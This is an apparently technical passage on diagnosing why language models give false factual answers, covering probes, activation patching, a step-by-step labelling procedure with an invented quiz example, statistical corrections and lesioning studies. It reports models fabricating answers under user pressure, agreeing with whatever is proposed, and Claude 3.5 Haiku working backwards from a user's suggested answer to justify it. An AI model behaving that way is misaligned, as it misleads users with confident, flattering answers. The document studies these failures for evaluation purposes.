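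One study trained two probes on the activations of each of seven models. The "knowledge" probe predicted whether a problem was unsolvable, and the "verbalization" probe predicted whether the model's response treated it as unsolvable. The knowledge probes reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.87, and the verbalization probes reached 0.83 to 0.94. The two probes in each model used different but overlapping directions in the activations. Responses in which the model abstained differed from fabricated ones more on the verbalization probe than on the knowledge probe.

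The researchers then told the models that the problem was very likely unsolvable. The table shows how often each probe's classification of an unsolvable problem changed compared with the standard prompt.

| Model | Only verbalization changed | Only knowledge changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 55.2% | 8.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.8% | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, without thinking | 27.1% | 9.6% | 12.2% |

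Xiros and colleagues conclude that the hint mainly changes models' statements about solvability and leaves their internal assessment unchanged. However, the way the probes were trained partly accounts for this result. Both were trained on activations pooled across all the prompts. The knowledge probe's correct label did not depend on the prompt, so training rewarded it for ignoring the prompt, whereas the verbalization probe's label changed whenever the model's behaviour did. A fairer test would train both probes on the standard prompt only and then check which probe's predictions change under the other prompts.

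Calling the first probe a "knowledge" probe also goes beyond the evidence, because its labels record only whether each problem was solvable. The probe may have picked up signs that a problem had been edited, even if the model never concluded that it was unsolvable.

Anthropic's researchers traced the effect of a user's suggestion more directly. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a cosine it couldn't work out, and told it what answer the user had got by hand. The attribution graph showed the model working backwards from that answer to an intermediate step that would produce it. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning changed to match. When asked for an easy square root, the model calculated it correctly whatever the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the user's pressure supplied the candidate answer, as "It was definitely Arctic Monkeys" can. The graph didn't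 show why the model relied on the hint, because the method doesn't explain what determines where the model attends.

### What an intervention adds

A probe's reading can accompany an error without reflecting its cause. For instance, obscure clubs may produce both weak familiarity features and wrong answers. If a tester changes only the feature and the answer changes too, obscurity can't be the whole explanation.

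In the solvability study, Xiros and colleagues pushed activations along the directions their probes had found. In Qwen3 4B, this made the model abstain on more of the unsolvable problems. At high strengths it also made the model reject 60% to 80% of the solvable ones, up from about 1%, until the researchers restricted the push to tokens where the knowledge probe already indicated an unsolvable problem. In Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, the same method changed the probes' readings but had no detectable effect on how often the models abstained. Gemma had shown the clearest separation in the table, yet the directions its probes read apparently don't control its behaviour. Another forum post, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, makes the general point that a model need not use a feature just because a probe can find it.

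Successful interventions need controls because a large enough push in any direction may disrupt a model. Ferrando and colleagues therefore compared their features with ten random ones, but their pushes were still about twice as large as the activation vectors they changed. Anthropic's researchers also needed strengths well above the natural ones, and activating "unknown name" features didn't make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan. Such results show that a feature can affect answers. If removing the feature at its ordinary strength changes a particular answer, that is better evidence that the feature was responsible for it.

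For a single error, patching between two wordings of a question is probably the most useful intervention. Suppose a model answers "Oasis", which is correct, to one wording and "Arctic Monkeys" to another. The tester copies the early-layer vector at "Boardwalk" from the successful run into the failed one. If the answer changes to "Oasis", the failure arose in enrichment. If it doesn't, the tester copies the later attention outputs at the end of the prompt. A change at that point would suggest that extraction failed. The successful prompt must not contain the word "Oasis", or the patch may just copy the answer across. As a control, the tester should copy the same activations from a question about another club.

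The same method works for pressure if we copy activations from the neutral run into the pressured one. If late activations restore "Oasis" and early ones don't, the pressure acted after the model had retrieved the fact. This result would agree with what the neutral and pressured answers already suggest, and would also show where in the process the pressure took effect.

Knowing where a process failed doesn't show where to repair it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that researchers could overwrite a stored fact by editing weights in layers other than those that causal tracing had identified. The tracing results didn't indicate which MLP layer would be best to edit. They helped with only one of several related tasks, and even there the choice of layer predicted success far better. Labelling an error as a failure of extraction is therefore no reason to retrain only the late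 layers. Yu and colleagues' repair method trains early and late layers together, so its success doesn't show that the two kinds of error need different treatment.

### Who can look inside

Outside evaluators can't run most of these tests on the leading models. Anthropic could study Claude 3.5 Haiku because it built the model. The other studies used open models with at most 31 billion parameters, and Gekhman and colleagues kept to small ones because sampling and grading 1,000 answers per question takes a lot of computation. Most of the work on recall also examines a single short answer, but many current models write out long reasoning first and may recall the fact at any point in it.

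One of the methods, asking the model whether a proposed answer is true, can also be used on closed models. In *Inside-Out*, this ranked answers better than the probability of producing them did, for every model and type of question. It captured much of what the probe could find in Llama 3 8B. An outsider can ask a chatbot many times whether Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, and do the same for Arctic Monkeys, James and Happy Mondays. Because the question contains the answer, this test shares the weaknesses of multiple choice, and a model that tends to agree will say "True" to everything. But if the model accepts Oasis and consistently rejects the others, that is some evidence that it has stored the fact.

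## Assigning causes and checking that the labels are right

Tests can give conflicting results for the same error, and an error can have more than one cause, so testers need fixed rules for turning results into a label. The procedure below starts with an error that remains after screening out bad questions and grading mistakes. Testers run each condition in 20 fresh conversations and count a result only if it occurs in at least 15 of them. If a model were equally likely to give either of two answers, it would have only about a 2% chance of giving a particular one that often.

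1. *Repeat the original prompt.* If the model doesn't answer falsely again in at least 15 runs, label the error undetermined.
2. *Remove the pressure.* Ask the plain question and allow "I don't know". If the model now answers correctly, the cause is pressure-induced fabrication and the procedure ends. If it abstains, record pressure and continue, because pressure explains why the model gave a name but not why it lacked the right one. If it still answers falsely, continue without recording pressure. If no result reaches 15, label the error undetermined.
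3. *Test whether the fact is stored.* Try completion, then paraphrases without hints. If either produces the answer far more often than it does for control questions, record recall failure. If both fail, try a first-token cue, multiple choice and thinking. If these fail too, record missing knowledge. If one of them succeeds, label the error undetermined, because the model may have guessed or, as in the profile that Calderon and colleagues call inference without encoding, worked the answer out.
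4. *Check confidence.* Do this only for errors that persisted in step 2. Add miscalibration if the model is overconfident on similar questions or answers them too readily.

If the original prompt contained no pressure, abstaining in step 2 shows only that the model was rightly unsure, so the tester should not record pressure as the cause.

### A thousand errors

In this invented example, a quiz company has collected 1,000 screened errors from an assistant instructed to answer every question.

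| Step | Errors tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the prompt | 1,000 | 940 recur, 60 undetermined |
| 2. Remove the pressure | 940 | 90 right, 210 abstentions, 600 still false, 40 undetermined |
| 3. Storage, after an abstention | 210 | 70 recall failure, 110 missing knowledge, 30 undetermined |
| 3. Storage, after a false answer | 600 | 270 recall failure, 240 missing knowledge, 90 undetermined |
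| 4. Confidence, for the recall failures | 270 | 180 with miscalibration, 90 without |
| 4. Confidence, for the missing knowledge | 240 | 150 with miscalibration, 90 without |

Of the 1,000 errors, 270 have a single cause (90 each for pressure, recall failure and missing knowledge), 510 have more than one, and 220 are undetermined. Recall failure contributes to 340 errors, missing knowledge to 350, miscalibration to 330 and pressure to 270. These counts add up to more than 1,000 because an error with several causes is counted once for each.

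To save time, a tester might instead assign each error the first cause whose test is positive. The next table shows the totals for three orders of testing, each leaving the 100 errors from steps 1 and 2 undetermined. It assumes that the 90 facts the model recalled without pressure would pass the completion test, and that the confidence test would be positive for 60 of the 90 persistent errors with unclear storage results.

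| Order of tests | Pressure | Recall failure | Missing knowledge | Miscalibration | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, storage, confidence | 300 | 270 | 240 | 60 | 130 |
| Storage, pressure, confidence | 30 | 430 | 350 | 60 | 130 |
| Confidence, pressure, storage | 300 | 90 | 90 | 390 | 130 |

The model and the test results are the same in all three rows, but the company would work on recall if it relied on the second row and on calibration if it relied on the third. Stopping at the first positive result is safe only when the model answers correctly without pressure, since a correct answer already shows it can recall the fact.

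### Facts that pass by luck

Many tests begin by choosing factual questions that the model seems to answer reliably. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, it will get it right six times out of six with probability 0.8⁶, or 26%. It will then get the same question wrong on the next attempt one time in five, even if nothing has changed.

If a model always gets 500 facts right and gets another 500 right 80% of the time, about 631 facts will pass all six tests, including 131 from the second group. If the tester then applies a pressure that has no effect, the model will still get about 26 of the 631 wrong, or 4%. This error rate is larger than some effects researchers want to measure, including that of the Alice–Bob story in WACK.

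The neutral repeat corrects for this. If the model makes 60 errors under pressure and 26 on the neutral repeat, pressure accounts for about 34 of the 60. Estimates of accuracy also need fresh samples, because each fact was chosen only if the model answered it correctly all six times.

Conversely, a question that the model often gets right can enter the set of errors after one unlucky answer. Step 1 of the procedure removes most such cases.

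Vision researchers have argued about a similar problem. In some experiments on unconscious perception, people glimpse a shape and rate how clearly they saw it. The researchers then analyse only the trials with the lowest rating, treating these as trials where people saw nothing. Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, object that a low rating doesn't isolate trials where people can't see the shape. In one of their datasets, people identified the shape on 59.0% of the lowest-rated trials and 68.8% of all trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

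Noise adds to the problem because some trials get the lowest rating by chance. Selected cases move back towards the average when researchers measure them again, and further when the measure is less reliable. Schmidt and colleagues point out that selecting people by their test scores distorts estimates of ability in the same way, which is the closest parallel to selecting facts with six right answers out of six.

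Their alternative is to track two measures across all the conditions, as in the vision experiments described earlier. A tester could group facts by how often the model got them right in one neutral batch, then use new batches to compare its accuracy under neutral and pressured conditions within each group. This would clearly show the effect of a pressure that affects only facts the model gets right some of the time, which a test limited to facts with perfect scores would mostly miss.

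Schmidt and colleagues also warn against taking several measurements at once. When people responded to a target, identified the hidden shape and rated its visibility on the same trial, their responses to the target slowed by 160 milliseconds. The hidden shape's influence also fell as the interval between the shapes grew, whereas it rose with the interval when people did the tasks separately. Asking a model for an answer and its confidence in the same reply could also change the answer, so it is safer to run each test in a separate conversation.

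### Correcting a share for an imperfect test

Even with fair sampling, a test will mislabel some errors. Its *sensitivity* is the share of true cases it detects, and its *specificity* is the share of other cases it correctly rules out. Suppose a storage test has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 for recall failure. If 200 of 1,000 errors are recall failures, the test will flag 180 of them, plus 15% of the other 800, which is 120. The observed share is therefore 30%, although the true share is 20%.

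A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 reverses the calculation:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The corrected share of recall failures is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15/0.75 = 0.20. The formula corrects the total but can't show which labels are wrong. Of the 300 errors flagged as recall failures, 120 are still mislabeled.

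Testers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a group of cases whose true cause they know. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty in those estimates. Let p be the observed share among n errors and θ the corrected share. If m₁ known recall failures give a sensitivity of q₁, and m₀ other known cases give a specificity of q₀, the standard error of θ is approximately

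√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With 1,000 errors and 100 calibration cases of each kind, the 95% interval for the true share is about 11% to 29%. Treating the sensitivity and specificity as exact would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 16% to 24%.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, because most of the errors are not recall failures. Using 150 calibration cases for specificity and 50 for sensitivity would narrow the interval to about 12% to 28% without adding cases. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten cases of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. They also adjust the interval for small samples and discuss categories beyond right and wrong, which are necessary when a battery of tests distinguishes several causes.

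When the test is barely better than chance, the denominator (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is small, which makes the corrected estimate unstable (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50, for example, the denominator is 0.10, so a one-point change in the observed share moves the corrected share by ten points.

The formula is also unreliable when the observed share is zero, because it then gives zero or a negative number no matter how many cases the test misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses an automated judge that flagged nothing in one batch, and argues that such a result provides no information about the true rate without independent human labels.

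The formula also assumes that the test is equally accurate on the calibration cases and on the errors under study. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had to assume this when it used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to correct results for 65,704 pairs. The assumption may also fail when testers reuse a calibration for another model. For example, if a stronger model guesses more article endings correctly, the completion test's specificity will fall.

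In that study of AI reviewers, the researchers calculated their confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole scientific papers, because comments on the same paper tend to resemble one another. Ten questions about Oasis are not independent evidence either, so a tester should resample them as a group.

### Paired tests and many comparisons

When a tester asks about the same facts in two conditions, the most informative cases are those where the result changes. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 facts right in the neutral repeat and 770 under pressure, with 50 facts going from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. McNemar's test compares those last two counts. If pressure had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as lopsided as 50 to 20 would occur about once in 2,000 tries. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would give a p-value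 of about 0.10 and probably miss the effect.

The neutral answers must come from the repeat. Every answer in the run used to choose the facts was right, so a comparison with that run could only show answers changing from right to wrong.

Running many comparisons makes false positives more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if there are no real effects. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would need a p-value below 0.0025. Testers can also reduce the risk by choosing a few main comparisons in advance and treating the others as exploratory.

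Labelling errors one by one is also a form of multiple testing. If 700 of 1,000 errors have nothing to do with pressure, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will wrongly attribute about 35 of them to pressure.

### Planting the cause

Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires cases with known causes, which testers can create by controlling what a model learns. In the best-known example, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, including a birth date, a university and an employer. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

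When the training text contained only one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order, the models could correctly predict the first token of each fact more than 99% of the time. But they correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about people in the second half. With five differently worded and shuffled biographies per person, they correctly answered 96.6%. The facts were the same, so the change in training text caused the improvement in recall.

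Probes suggested why. With one biography per person, a probe on the model's activations just after the name identified the employer's first token only about 1% of the time. It was reliable only at the word just before the employer, after the other facts had appeared, so the model had apparently tied the employer to the preceding text rather than to the person. With five shuffled biographies per person, the probe was almost always right as soon as the name appeared.

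A tester can use this method to create errors with two of the causes. People with one biography in the training data provide cases of recall failure, and people left out of it provide cases of missing knowledge. The tester uses people with five biographies to check that the battery recognises ordinary recall. Someone who doesn't know which group each person is in then runs the battery. If it classifies 90 of 100 people with one biography as recall failures, and 15 of 100 people left out, its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity, for distinguishing recall failure from missing knowledge, is 0.85.

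The tester should train a separate model on each group, or at least check that the groups behave as planned. Allen-Zhu and Li found that including varied biographies of some people also improved recall of facts about people who had only one. In the completion test, a model trained on single biographies may fail to continue "Anya Briar Forger worked at" but succeed when it sees her whole biography up to that point. Whether the fact is classified as stored could therefore depend on how much text the tester supplies.

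Errors about invented biographies are also easier to diagnose than errors about real facts. The researchers chose most of the invented facts at random, so there was usually no obvious wrong answer like "Arctic Monkeys", and the model had little to base a guess on. Specificity measured on these errors is probably higher than it would be on real ones.

Testers can use a larger model without training it from scratch. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes continuing the pretraining of an existing model on some synthetic facts while withholding others, so that only the included facts become known.

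Planting a cause at several strengths also helps, since a valid battery should measure more of the cause as its strength increases. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) shows how this can work in a study of forgetting. The researchers taught models the countries of invented places whose names resembled those of real cities to different degrees. The more a model's representations of the invented names overlapped with those of real cities, the more real facts it forgot. The models learned the new facts in every condition, so differences in learning could not explain the result.

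None of these studies deliberately induced miscalibration or susceptibility to pressure. In principle, a tester could train one copy of a model to state high confidence regardless of accuracy and another to give in to user pressure on a chosen set of facts, then check whether the battery can distinguish the two copies.

### Damaging a known component

Researchers can also create errors with a known cause by damaging part of a model, as a stroke damages part of a brain. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026 and scored the damaged models with tests for aphasia. These tests measure language problems rather than factual errors, but the studies are a useful trial of the general method.

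*The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2025) adapts a clinical test for models that can only read and write. Its four parts cover writing short passages, understanding words, understanding sentences and repeating text exactly. Scorers check the passages for 19 symptoms, such as empty speech and invented words.

Even experts often disagreed about the symptoms. On 82 texts with more than one human scorer, the average kappa, weighted towards common symptoms, was 0.286 between humans and 0.255 between an automated scorer and the human consensus. A plain average across symptoms gave misleading values of 0.061 for humans and 0.794 for the automated scorer, because some symptoms never occurred and the automated scorer received a perfect score on them for never reporting them. A battery for factual errors could get a misleadingly high score for the same reason if its validation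 set contained hardly any errors from one of the causes.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) then used the test on five models with about a billion parameters each. They set 25% to 100% of the weights to zero in one attention or MLP component of one layer at a time, which gave 112,426 outputs. Attention and MLP damage caused at least one symptom about equally often (in 56.8% and 59.4% of responses, respectively), but the mix of symptoms differed. MLP damage led to more text that was vague, formulaic or off-topic, while attention damage did relatively more harm to fluency and the form of words.

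The difference was consistent across three families of models but small, with an overall distance of 3.73 percentage points (interval 2.45 to 5.66) between the two symptom profiles. Averages over thousands of outputs can reveal a gap of that size, but it is far too small to identify the damaged component from one response. Similarly, a battery for factual errors could estimate how often each cause occurs but be poor at diagnosing single errors.

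The damaged models also didn't resemble patients much. Word-finding difficulty appeared in 22.2% of the human texts and 0.3% of the models' outputs, while repetitive loops appeared in 10.9% and 43.4%, respectively. A symptom that helps distinguish types of aphasia in people may therefore be of little use for models.

The effect of disabling chosen components in a model should be compared with the effect of random damage of the same size. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for the components most involved when a model learned to imitate patients with Broca's aphasia (halting, ungrammatical speech) or Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech with little meaning). They then disabled up to 2% of the components in two models. Targeted damage lowered scores on a text version of a clinical test more than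 random damage of the same size did.

This shows that the chosen components mattered, but a lower total score doesn't show that the damage caused the intended type of aphasia. In one of the two models, which had no separate "experts" in its MLP layers, the scores for the two types of damage soon converged. The clinical cut-off doesn't help much either, because a score below 93.8 counts as aphasia and the undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82.

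A stricter check is to test whether the label holds on new material. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) used a classifier to search for attention heads (the parallel units of an attention sublayer) whose removal would make a model sound aphasic when it told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a sandwich. The search reached its target in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models. For seven of those models, experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged models' answers on those two tasks.

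But when the researchers gave the models other prompts, the intended type, Broca's or Wernicke's, appeared in only 1 of 184 answers. The damage did still impair the models, which got a median of 4 of 15 short questions right, compared with 8.5 before. The sets of heads for the two types also overlapped heavily. The search had found damage that produced the intended label on one answer, much as a model can answer correctly six times by luck and seem to know a fact reliably when it doesn't. A tester who selects lesions, prompts or probes because they produce a certain label should therefore confirm that label on new questions.

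In the most informative design, researchers predict what should stay the same as well as what should change. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added noise to a model that names pictures, then compared its errors with those of 88 patients on 175 pictures. Because the model produces text and has no stage for assembling speech sounds, they predicted that its errors of meaning, such as "dog" for a cat, would occur on the same pictures as the patients', but that two kinds of sound-related error would not.

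The results mostly fitted. Of the eight response categories, which included correct answers, six correlated across pictures at between 0.32 and 0.50, while the two sound-related ones correlated at only 0.11 and 0.08. The researchers didn't correct for testing eight categories, but the six stronger correlations would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

The difference between the two groups is less certain than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest. The interval was 0.17 to 0.46 for errors of meaning and −0.04 to 0.26 for similar-sounding words (such as "mat" for a cat), so the two overlap. As with Crawford's criteria for patients, the researchers would need to test the difference itself.

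None of these studies validated a battery for factual errors by damaging a model. An obvious experiment is to disable early MLP sublayers in one copy of a model and late attention in another, with random damage of the same size as a control. If the accounts of recall described earlier are right, the battery should report more missing knowledge in the first copy and more recall failure in the second. It should also be run on facts that the damage did not affect, to check that it doesn't report new causes there.

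### Does the label predict the remedy?

For most users, a label is useful only if it helps them choose a remedy. A direct test is to randomly assign each error under a label to one of two remedies, such as letting the model think before it answers or giving it a search tool.

| Label | Corrected by thinking | Corrected by search |
|---|---|---|
| Recall failure | 60 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Missing knowledge | 8 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

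Search works almost equally well under both labels, so its results are weak evidence about whether the labels are right. The results for thinking differ clearly between the two labels. A developer who can't offer search could also use the labels to predict where thinking helps enough to justify the extra computation.

The remedy must differ from the test that produced the label. If an error was labeled a recall failure because a paraphrase elicited the right answer, the same paraphrase will correct it whether or not the label is right. Kim and colleagues' semantic illusions and WACK's errors on known facts were easier to correct than other errors, and that comparison is more persuasive when the correction method has not already been used on the model.

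Errors are easier to correct on questions that the model sometimes gets right, so a label should also predict more than the success rate does. Testers can check this by comparing errors with the same success rate on the original prompt. If recall failures are still easier to correct than other errors, the label adds information that repeated sampling does not provide.

If miscalibration is the right label, raising the threshold for answering or improving the calibration of the model's confidence should remove a much larger share of false answers than of correct ones. If pressure is the right label, deleting the demand from the prompt should reduce false answers on new questions of the same kind, and deleting an unrelated instruction of similar length should not.

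### What to report

A report on the invented quiz assistant might contain the following entries. The intervals for the observed shares allow for sampling error only.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, dates of the runs, system prompt, temperature, thinking off, no tools |
| Errors | 1,000 screened errors, with the number removed and the reasons |
| Causes, including mixtures | Missing knowledge 35% (32–38%), recall failure 34% (31–37%), miscalibration 33% (30–36%), pressure 27% (24–30%) |
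| Undetermined | 22% (19–25%): 60 did not recur, 40 gave mixed results without pressure, 120 gave unclear storage results |
| Correction for test error | Recall failure 25% (17–34%), using a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 from 100 planted cases each |
| Conditions | Every prompt and paraphrase, 20 runs per condition, a mark of 15 |
| Comparisons | Which ones the testers planned, how many they ran and how they corrected for the number |
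| Validation | Results on planted causes, new questions and remedies |

The undetermined cases should stay in the total. If the company dropped them, recall failure would rise from 34% to 44% of the remaining errors, which is a fair estimate only if the undetermined cases resemble the others. Without that assumption, recall failure could contribute to anywhere from 34% to 56% of all the errors, even before correcting for test error.

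The labels depend on the list of conditions, which is why Kim and colleagues call theirs diagnostics rather than fixed properties of a model. Two reports are comparable only if they used the same tests and pass marks.

The exact version matters because an update can change how a model recalls facts, how confident it is and how it responds to pressure. A company that keeps a few hundred of its diagnosed errors, along with some questions the model answered correctly, can rerun them after each update. If the pattern of answers has changed, the company should repeat the full battery of tests before relying on the old labels.
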